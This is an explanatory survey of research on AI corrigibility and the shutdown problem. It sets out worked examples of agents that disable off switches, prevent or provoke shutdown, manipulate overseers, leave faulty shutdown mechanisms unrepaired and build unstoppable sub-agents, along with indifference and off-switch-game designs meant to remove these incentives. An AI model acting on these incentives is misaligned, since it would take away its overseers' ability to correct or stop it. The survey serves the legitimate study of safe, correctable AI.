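# Corrigibility of advanced AI agents: Bayesian deference and the impossibility results

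## What corrigibility requires and why capable agents might lack it

A corrigible AI agent lets people change its goals or shut it down, and does not act to prevent, provoke or manipulate their decision. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute brought the term into AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015). They asked whether anyone could build a powerful system with no incentive to resist repairs to its goals. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

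Whoever runs a simple program can halt and edit it at will, so the problem rarely arises there. It is an open question whether an agent can stay corrigible once it is more capable than its overseer, the person or group entitled to correct it. Some researchers study this question by proving that reasonable-looking requirements on the agent contradict one another. Others try to give the agent a reason to defer, which means leaving a decision to the overseer when the agent could act alone. They usually do this by making the agent uncertain about what the overseer wants.

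### The conditions

Soares and colleagues concentrate on shutdown, which they regard as a crude form of correction and therefore a good test case. The overseer has a shutdown button and has written down a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a numerical score. The overseer does not fully trust that rule. A satisfactory agent then meets five conditions:

1. It shuts down if the overseer presses the button.
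2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues the goal that the utility function describes.

Without the fifth condition the problem would be trivial, because a machine that sits idle meets the other four. The second and third are hard to meet together. Hudson (2025) illustrates this in *Corrigibility Transformation* with a small grid. To reach its target, an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default, the best-scoring agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer bans refusal, the agent first detours to press the button. If the designer rewards compliance instead, the agent goes back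 over the tile to trigger a request it would not otherwise have received. An early design called utility indifference tries to balance the incentives to prevent and to cause shutdown requests by adjusting the agent's utility so that the agent values stopping and continuing equally.

Papers word and number the conditions differently. Soares and colleagues also give a looser, four-part definition for correction in general, under which the agent must not deceive the programmers and should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) labels the five shutdown conditions S1 to S5, while *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) uses S1 to S4 for the looser four, so "S2" is a ban on blocking the button in Nayebi's paper and a ban on deception in Thorstad's. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) has three conditions: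 the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently.

Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage one. This is reasonable for the catastrophic cases Thorstad has in mind, but risky as a general rule. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that values shutdown highly enough, and cannot reach the button, could deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

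A corrigible agent must obey requests to shut down, and it must also not prevent people from making them. Carey and Everitt (2023) illustrate the difference in *Human Control* with a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot might ignore a request to stop by opening a new window, or it might avoid disobeying by steering the conversation so that the user never makes the request. Carey and Everitt therefore set three requirements. Obedience means that the system shuts down with probability 1 whenever the human asks. Vigilance means that the agent ensures the human asks whenever, on the information they have, stopping has the higher expected value for them. Caution means that shutdown never leaves the human worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a perfectly vigilant human would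 never want to stop it.

These conditions concern behaviour, whereas the five above mostly concern incentives. Their advantage is that an outsider can test them without looking inside the agent. But an agent that would manipulate its overseer but cannot yet do so also passes the test. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build such a system.

### Expected utility and the value of free information

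Most of the theory treats the agent as an expected-utility maximiser, which for each option weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an agent that manages a firm's storage must decide whether to delete a folder of old files. It assigns probability 0.7 to the overseer wanting them deleted. Deleting unwanted files is worth 10, deleting files the overseer still needs is worth −20, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. The expected utility of deletion is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the agent deletes the folder.

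The figure of 0.7 is the agent's prior, its probability before some piece of evidence. Now let it check, at no cost, whether the folder carries a "keep" label. It believes that the overseer labels 80% of the folders they need and, through carelessness, 20% of those they do not. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

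The chance of finding a label is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. If the agent finds one, its probability that the files are unwanted falls to 0.14 / 0.38, about 0.37, and it leaves the folder alone. If it finds none, the probability rises to 0.56 / 0.62, about 0.90, and it deletes the files. An agent that holds probabilities over hypotheses and revises them in this way is a Bayesian agent.

The table shows how much the agent gains by looking before it acts. Each entry is the value of an action given what the agent finds, multiplied by the chance of finding it.

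| Finding | Delete | Leave | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | −3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| No label | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 4.4 |

An agent that decides without looking has to take one of the two action columns whole, and the better one is worth 1. An agent that looks first can take the better entry in each row, which comes to 4.4. The same reasoning works for any number of actions and findings, because a sum of row-by-row maxima is never smaller than the largest column sum. The statistician I. J. Good published this as a theorem in 1967:

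Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ EU(aⱼ)

Here the Eₖ are the possible findings, the aⱼ are the actions, and EU is expected utility. Free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

However, the gain is zero whenever the same action is best whatever the agent finds. If the storage agent starts from a prior of 0.98 instead of 0.7, deletion has a positive expected value even if the agent finds a label, so the agent expects 9.4 whether it looks or not. For this particular label, the agent has no reason to look if its prior is above 8/9.

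*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) identifies a further gap, between learning and deferring. An agent that learns something keeps all its options, but one that defers can no longer hear "no" and go ahead anyway. At a prior of 0.7, the storage agent loses no expected utility if the "keep" label is binding, because it would have left a labelled folder alone anyway. At 0.98, a binding label blocks deletions that the agent rates as worth making on average, so its expected utility drops from 9.4 to 7.76, and it would rather read the label and ignore it. Good's theorem therefore supports deference only while the overseer's answer would change the agent's decision, which depends on the prior and on how reliable the agent thinks the overseer is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off or wait for a human who may switch it off, and its argument for waiting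 is closely related to Good's theorem.

The theorem assumes that the information leaves the agent's options and values unchanged, and that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that the last assumption holds for any real machine. Exact updating is NP-hard, at least as hard as the travelling-salesman problem, so agents will approximate, and if there is any chance of a faulty update, there is some decision in which refusing free information is the better choice. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers, under the plausible decision rules for such agents. These exceptions may matter little for most everyday decisions, but they matter a good deal to anyone who wants a guarantee.

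### The argument that agents will avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument in a line that Hudson quotes: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." It takes very little to make it precise. Let V be the value, by the agent's own utility function, of carrying on, and V₀ the value of stopping. Let p be the probability that the overseer will ask the agent to stop, and c the cost of disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)V + pV₀, and disabling it is worth V − c. The agent does better by disabling it whenever

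c < p(V − V₀).

If the coffee is worth 10, stopping is worth 0 and the chance of a request is 0.2, the agent should accept a loss of up to 2 to disable the switch. It has this incentive even without a fear of death or a programmed wish to survive. If stopping is worth more than the coffee (V₀ > V), the incentive reverses, and the agent gains by provoking a shutdown.

The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. An agent that maximises U uses U to judge a future in which it maximises something else, and usually scores that future badly. Soares and colleagues stress that this holds even if the agent knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Understanding the mistake gives it no reason to help correct it. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how agents respond to shutdown requests, cites work since 2008 for the view that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal.

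Thorstad objects that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Survival may help an agent achieve some goal without serving everything it cares about, taken together. The agent may also value human wellbeing or respect for people's wishes, and these could count against resisting. Without assumptions about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them, we cannot conclude what it will do, let alone what it will do when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which is the case that interests Thorstad.

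The objection is right about the logic, and in the inequality it means that c may be large or V₀ high. But a concern for people does not remove the incentive if the concern is misconceived. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to correct it by voicing their dissatisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist anyone trying to stop it from drugging them. A goal that gives weight to the correction itself would help, but the designer cannot count on having specified that part correctly either.

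### What greater capability changes

Soares and colleagues say the problem starts when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking access to the shutdown button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents without a button. Each of these actions would lower c. Greater capability also tends to raise V, since a more capable agent achieves more by continuing.

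Capability also changes p, because a capable agent can foresee the request. An agent that knows which behaviour alarms its overseer can avoid that behaviour until correction is no longer possible, and until then its record looks the same as a corrigible agent's. It may also have far more time to plan. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Switching speed does not directly measure thinking speed, but current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people do.

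A designer might respond by penalising deception and every known form of tampering. Soares and colleagues expect this to fail against a capable agent, because the agent would then have a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They consider even an unsuccessful search a bad sign, because it means the designers have built a machine that looks for ways to get around them.

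*The Off-Switch Game* covers the case where the human knows a key fact that the robot does not, which gives the robot an obvious reason to wait. Such facts become rarer as the agent learns more. In the storage example, its prior rises from 0.7 towards 0.98, where the label no longer affects its choice. The agent may then be right about the files, or its prior may be badly wrong, and it cannot tell which from its own calculation.

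### What an impossibility result shows

An impossibility result is a proof that certain conditions cannot all hold together. Nayebi gives one for the corrigibility of agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single numerical reward. No single reward function satisfies all five shutdown conditions across the whole class of environments with three features: an action that switches the agent off permanently, with zero reward from then on; an action that replaces all later rewards with a larger constant; and states that humans regard as catastrophic but the reward function scores as positive. Nayebi then replaces the single reward with five separate ones, weighted so that deference outranks the task.

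This is the normal way out of an impossibility result. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti 2021), a study of impossibility proofs in physics, argues that such a proof shows that several elements contradict one another but leaves open which to reject. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five explicit conditions, that the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. Most physicists considered the matter closed. In the early 1970s three groups with other aims combined them anyway, in what became supersymmetry. They used a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula had assumed without listing it among their five conditions.

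The background assumptions of a theorem about corrigibility therefore deserve as much attention as its conclusion. Thornley proves theorems suggesting that an agent that meets some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button, even when it must give up something it values to do so. This result can be read as a reason for despair or as a list of conditions to try doing without. Some will be hard to drop, because an agent that doesn't pursue its goal competently escapes every such theorem but isn't useful.

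A theorem of this kind also does not predict how often real agents will misbehave. Nayebi's theorem covers a whole class of environments, and a particular reward function may still work well in one of them. Designing an agent that breaks one of the theorem's assumptions avoids the proof, but does not show that the agent is corrigible.

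## Making an agent indifferent to its off switch, 2010 to 2016

If an agent resists shutdown because it would lose utility, a designer can try to compensate for the loss. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) made the first formal proposal of this kind. It describes an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against people. A highly capable AI could take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, taking control would be wasted effort, and it would probably leave the detonator alone even if it turned against people.

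In Armstrong's scheme the explosion depends on a chance event X, and the explosives go off if X = 1. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let U(E₁) be the average utility of those in which X = 1, and U(E₀) the average utility of those in which X = 0. For each world ω in which the explosives go off, the designer replaces the agent's utility u(ω) with

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

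and leaves all other utilities as they were. The two groups of worlds now have the same average value. Armstrong proves that until X happens, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion.

*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a blog post on the same scheme, warns against the simpler approach of making the agent believe that the explosives can never go off. A capable agent might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and, because it would still prefer to survive, change them back.

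Armstrong also pointed out two weaknesses. If the agent becomes certain that X = 1, the formula requires the average utility of worlds that are now impossible, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommended setting X by a quantum measurement, because no agent, however intelligent, can be certain of the outcome in advance. The second weakness is that a self-improving agent might rewrite its own utility function. It would probably keep the correction, but Armstrong could not prove that it would.

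### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. In their model, the agent takes an action, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards it for stopping. If the designer simply replaces U_N with U_S when the button is pressed, the agent will try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which gives it more utility.

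Adding a fixed number to U_S can balance the two cases, but not for long. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from a shutdown. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints MIRI's later account of this work, describes the opposite case, in which an agent suffers a setback and presses its own button because shutdown now pays better. The compensation therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues give the agent U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

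f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E is the expected value given the action a and what follows the bar. The first part of f is a bonus equal to the value the agent would expect if it carried on, which removes its incentive to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the value the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its incentive to cause a press.

Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0. The compensation is then 100 − 0 = 100. If the chance of a button press is 0.2, the agent expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (0 + 100) = 100, and if the chance is 0.9 it still expects 100. Without the compensation, the agent would give up as much as 20 to rule out a press with a 0.2 chance. With it, the agent won't give up anything, because giving up 1 to block the button would lower both the value of running and the compensation to 99.

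The agent also obeys the shutdown button. By the time it sees the press, its first action has already fixed f(a), so it can only improve its score under U_S, which it does by shutting down.

### Three failures

By the same arithmetic, the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose a fault in the shutdown mechanism means that the agent's machinery would keep running, out of control, after the button is pressed. This outcome has a utility of −1,000 under U_S, and repairing the fault lowers utility by 1.

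| | Repair | No repair |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99 | 1,100 |
| Value if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent prefers to leave the fault unrepaired, no matter how little utility the repair would use up or how bad the failed shutdown would be. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, attributes this to the minus sign in front of U_S, which means that anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount. An agent that can edit its own code would therefore delete its shutdown function for even the slightest gain.

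Successors and sub-agents have the same defect. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent could make the software halt the machines safely when someone presses the button, but it won't if doing so takes even a little extra time.

The third failure arises because the calculation leaves out the probability of a press. Before a press, the agent ranks its actions by E[U_N | no press; a] alone, as an ordinary agent would if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. It would begin a ten-year project even if it were almost certain to be shut down the next day. More seriously, it makes distorted bets. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then "no press"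 implies heads, and the agent expects 10. So it builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

The compensation can create incentives both to cause and to prevent a press, which it was meant to remove. An agent that cannot reach the button could commit itself to provoking a press after every disappointing outcome. If it knew that its overseers would stop it after an outcome with a very high U_N, it would have an incentive to change the overseers.

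Soares and colleagues did not fix any of these failures, but they thought the distorted bets "may be fixable". The agent treats the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. It could instead calculate how the coin would land if nobody pressed the button, which is heads half the time, with or without the arm. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor later proposed such a rule, which cuts the link between the button and its causes inside the calculation. According to Arbital, researchers suspect that this rule has problems too. The agent can no longer take account of real correlations between the button and other events, so it may give a very low probability to the world it is actually in.

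Soares and colleagues thought the missing incentive to preserve shutdown was harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation that is central to the method. They report that the version of indifference in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) avoids this failure but still leads to bad gambles. They also left open how much effort an agent should put into staying correctable. Without a limit, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, as some later designs do by not ranking life spans.

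### Learners that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied the narrower problem of whether repeated interruptions distort what an agent learns, assuming its reward function is correct. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for the outdoor job from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wants the boxes brought in.

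"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) proposes leaving the agent's observations alone and taking over its behaviour for a while, as if it had chosen the interrupting actions itself. Under the paper's definition, an agent is safely interruptible if, despite these interruptions, its own choices become as good in the long run as those of an agent that nobody will ever interrupt. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any behaviour imposed during the interruption. Constant interruptions could prevent the agent from ever trying some actions, so the definition allows the interruption button to fail some of the time, as long as the chance that a press takes effect rises towards 1.

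Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, already has this property. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the entry towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it received, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts the future. The maximum means that the agent values the next state by the best action available there, whatever it actually does next. Say the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced shutdown is worth 0. Even if rain leads to a shutdown, the robot credits going outside with γ × 1. Interruptions affect how often it visits each entry in the table, but not the value that the entry approaches. As long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state, it learns the right values.

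Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. After a shutdown, the robot's update values going outside at γ × 0, so if it rains often enough, the robot learns to avoid the door. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing Sarsa slightly so that, during an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They also prove a weaker, time-averaged result for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment but that no computer could run.

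These proofs are about learning and don't cover an agent that plans ways to avoid interruption. As Arbital points out, a Q-learner assumes that it will always take the best action, so it cannot represent the possibility of being interrupted. Even the idealised agent, which plans far ahead, leaves interruptions out of its forecasts. An agent that understood what the button does could try to stop people from pressing it, even if it had never been interrupted. Q-learning is safe because it ignores possible interruptions, which a very capable agent is unlikely to do.

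Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every learning method could be made safe in this way, for example policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly. Their definition also does not suit an interruption scheduled for 2 a.m. every night, since the agent should prepare for it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the limit, so it cannot be assumed for an arbitrary agent in use.

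### Later repairs and what they assume

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) returned to agents that plan and simulated an all-knowing one that runs a car factory. Petrol cars earn it 2 each until people press a button, and −2 each afterwards, while electric cars always earn 1. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay, and if the lobbying is effective enough, nobody presses the button during the factory's 25 time steps. The 2015 formula does not stop this. The agent knows exactly when the press will come, so "given no press" describes an impossible event and the compensation has no defined value.

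Holtman's compensation is

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

where x is the state of the world at the moment of the press, V_N(x) is the value of carrying on from there under the normal reward, and V_S(x) is the value of going on under the shutdown reward. The agent no longer assumes that there was no press. In the coin example, an agent that loses the bet and triggers the arm is compensated only for what it could still have earned after losing. When Holtman simulated a double-or-nothing bet of this kind, the agent with the 2015 formula accepted it even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent didn't accept until the chance reached 50%, where it was indifferent. It also stopped lobbying.

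Holtman preserves the agent's ability to shut down by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever the world reaches a state in which the agent could no longer meet a minimum standard under the shutdown reward. In the simulation, the agent then gives up one car to protect the electric assembly line that it will need after the button is pressed. With the compensation alone, it lets the line fail. The penalty also makes the agent choose a stoppable sub-agent to run a second line of petrol cars. It would not have this effect if the sub-agent made only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that capable agents will usually try to keep control of what they build.

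Holtman proves that the agent obeys the button and otherwise follows its normal reward with the added penalty. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent can always keep its reward function intact and that doing so is among its best options. The second assumption fails if someone offers a large enough bribe. In one simulation, the agent deletes its compensation in return for six extra petrol cars. A heavy penalty for changes to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but also makes the agent easy to blackmail.

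Disabling the button must also reduce production. If it has no effect on production, the agent is indifferent between disabling the button and leaving it alone, and if it increases production by even 1%, the agent may do it. The original proof further assumes that the world reacts the same way whichever reward function the agent is running. Otherwise the agent gains by building a device that would sabotage production if it detected the shutdown reward, because the device lowers V_S in the agent's calculation and so raises its compensation. A revised design removes this assumption. Holtman later found that an agent can meet all the stated conditions and still do some lobbying for other reasons.

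Hudson reaches the same balance differently. The agent can refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one. Its reward for each action is the value that action would have if the agent refused correction, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, so it accepts the correction to get the bonus. In the grid example, it walks straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. However, the agent still chooses its actions as if it were going to refuse every correction, and like Holtman's, it needs a button that carries at least a small penalty for disabling it.

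## Deference from uncertainty in the off-switch game, 2016 to 2017

The indifference designs give the agent a goal of its own and then try to keep shutdown from lowering its expected utility. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the University of California, Berkeley, set out a general model of an agent that instead tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing what that utility is. This uncertainty gives the agent a reason to pay attention to what the human does.

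Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers from a person's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with aligning an agent this way. An agent that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts their reward as its own will want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the learner where to find the spare coffee.

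Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game with two players, a human and a robot, who always receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the human knows its value. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action, and then see the other's action. The robot gains by learning about θ and the human gains by teaching the robot, although the rules don't require either.

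In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human's most valuable pair is two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then infer that staples are worth more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, that pair is worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first pair and gains 4.1 from the robot's production.

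Solving such games takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described these models mainly as a tool for analysis. Hadfield-Menell did not expect that building the AI systems of the time this way would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available methods of Bayesian inference could not track the kinds of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need to track.

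### The three moves

*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four researchers, applies the model to a single decision. The agent is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U but cannot write down the utility function behind it, and the agent has only a probability distribution over U. The agent moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the agent off.

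| Agent's move | Human chooses "off" | Human chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In the game, the agent decides whether the human can use the switch. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the aim was to understand the agent's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model needed an option without oversight.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A human who always decides correctly allows the action if it is worth 10 and stops it if it is worth −20, so waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The agent gains 2 by waiting, because it avoids a 0.1 chance of losing 20.

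### Why the agent waits

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U]. Without the human, the agent can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. Its incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of these:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* covers a rational human, who allows an action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. With such a human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The proof compares waiting with each alternative:

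1. Waiting gives the agent U if U is positive and 0 if it is not.
2. Acting gives the same result when U is positive, but a worse one when U is negative. On average, waiting gains P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] over acting.
3. Switching off gives the same result when U is negative, but a worse one when U is positive. On average, waiting gains P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] over switching off.
4. Δ is the smaller of these two gains. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the agent gives some probability to each sign of U.

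In the example the gains are 2 and 9, so Δ is 2. The gain of 9 means that the agent has no reason to switch itself off, as an agent with the simplest shutdown rewards might. As in Good's theorem, the gain comes from information. Here that information is the human's answer, which shows whether U is positive or negative.

The theorem holds however confident the agent is, but the incentive to wait can become very small. If the agent is 99.9% sure that the action is worth 10, and otherwise it is worth −20, waiting gains it only 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. The incentive also shrinks when the agent's belief about U is normally distributed. With a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9, as in the example, the agent gains about 1.12 by waiting for a human who always decides correctly. If the standard deviation falls to 3, it gains about 0.01.

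An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision. If it knows that the action is worth 10, it is indifferent between acting and waiting for a human who never errs. If the human wrongly stops such actions 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5, so the agent prefers to act. The Berkeley researchers prove that waiting is optimal for an agent with no uncertainty only if the human is rational.

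### Why the human's choice must depend on the action

Uncertainty does not help if the agent cannot learn anything more, because it then behaves exactly as if it were certain that the reward equalled its average. In the example, an agent that cannot find out whether the action is worth 10 or −20 can only compare the average of 7 with 0, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly prove that, in the office-supplies game, the robot maximises the reward for its mean estimate of θ once the human has finished teaching. If it believes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it behaves as though θ were 1/6.

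This is why designers of planning agents could usually ignore uncertainty about the reward. An off switch changes this only if the human's use of it is evidence about U. If the human allows the action with a fixed probability p, whatever its value, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This lies between E[U] and 0, so waiting is never better than the better of acting and switching off.

Suppose instead that the human in the example makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth

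0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 8.45

which is still more than 7, so the agent waits. This human stops the action 14% of the time overall. When that happens, the probability that the action is harmful rises from 0.1 to about 0.68, and its expected value falls from 7 to about −10.4. The agent has good reason to accept the decision.

Now suppose lightning, instead of the human, stops the agent 14% of the time. Lightning is no more likely to strike when the action is harmful, so the agent expects only 0.86 × 7 = 6.02 if it stays exposed. It would rather protect itself and act, which is worth 7.

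*The Off-Switch Game* treats the 2015 model by Soares and colleagues as essentially the lightning case, because whether the button is pressed in that model does not depend on the value of the action. The best a designer can then achieve is indifference. Hadfield-Menell similarly told Filan that the 2015 agent cannot learn more about its utility, whereas the agent in the off-switch game can learn from the human. The result that applies to a future system therefore depends on what that system believes it can still learn.

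### Human error and the agent's uncertainty

Some people should not be able to switch a robot off. The Berkeley researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and a toddler who presses the off switch is probably not responding to a fault in the driving.

In the +10/−20 example, if the human is equally likely to err about good and bad actions, waiting is worth 9 − 11ε, where ε is the error rate. The agent waits as long as ε is below 2/11, or about 18%. Real people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake, so *The Off-Switch Game* uses a model in which the error rate depends on U:

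π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

If β is close to 0, the human almost always chooses correctly. As β grows, the human's choice approaches a coin toss. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops the +10 action 12% of the time but allows the −20 action only 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth 7.89, so the agent still waits. With β = 10, these error rates rise to 27% and 12%, and waiting is worth only 6.34, so the agent acts without asking. The agent switches from waiting to acting at a β of about 7.5.

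For an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. If μ is positive, the agent's best guess is that it should act, and C means that the human stops the agent.

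The derivation uses the fact that, for normally distributed U, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. When μ is positive, subtracting μ, the value of acting at once, leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]). Here 1 − E[π(U)] is P(C), the probability that the human stops the action.

The term |μ|P(C) is what the agent would lose if the human overruled it at random. The term with σ² is what it gains because the human's choices depend on U. The agent therefore defers only if its uncertainty is large enough to make up for the human's mistakes. If the human is on average no more likely to allow better actions than worse ones, the agent has no reason to wait, however uncertain it is.

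Making the agent as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because an agent that has no idea what people want can't choose a sensible action to propose. The Berkeley researchers modelled a designer who knows how customers' preferences vary and who programs an agent that receives a noisy signal of each customer's preference. If the designer makes the agent treat the signal as less reliable than it is, the agent has a stronger incentive to wait, but the customer gets less value from it. The average value is highest when the agent's uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss from adding uncertainty also grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from, so it is likely to be worse for more complex decisions. Safety and usefulness both depend on the agent having the right amount of uncertainty, and the game assumes that it does.

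### Other beliefs and patterns of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered normal beliefs and the β formula unrealistic and looked for a more general rule. They describe the agent's decision with five numbers. In simpler notation, p is the probability that the action is good, g is the average benefit of a good action, and b is the average harm of a bad one. The human correctly allows a good action with probability r₊ and correctly stops a bad one with probability r₋. Then:

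Value of acting = pg − (1 − p)b

Value of waiting = p r₊ g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)b

The theorem as printed has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the last line of its proof is correct. Subtracting one value from the other shows that the agent prefers waiting to acting when

(1 − p) r₋ b > p(1 − r₊)g.

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit the human blocks by mistake. For the human who errs 5% of the time, these are 0.1 × 0.95 × 20 = 1.9 and 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the agent gains the difference, 1.45, by waiting.

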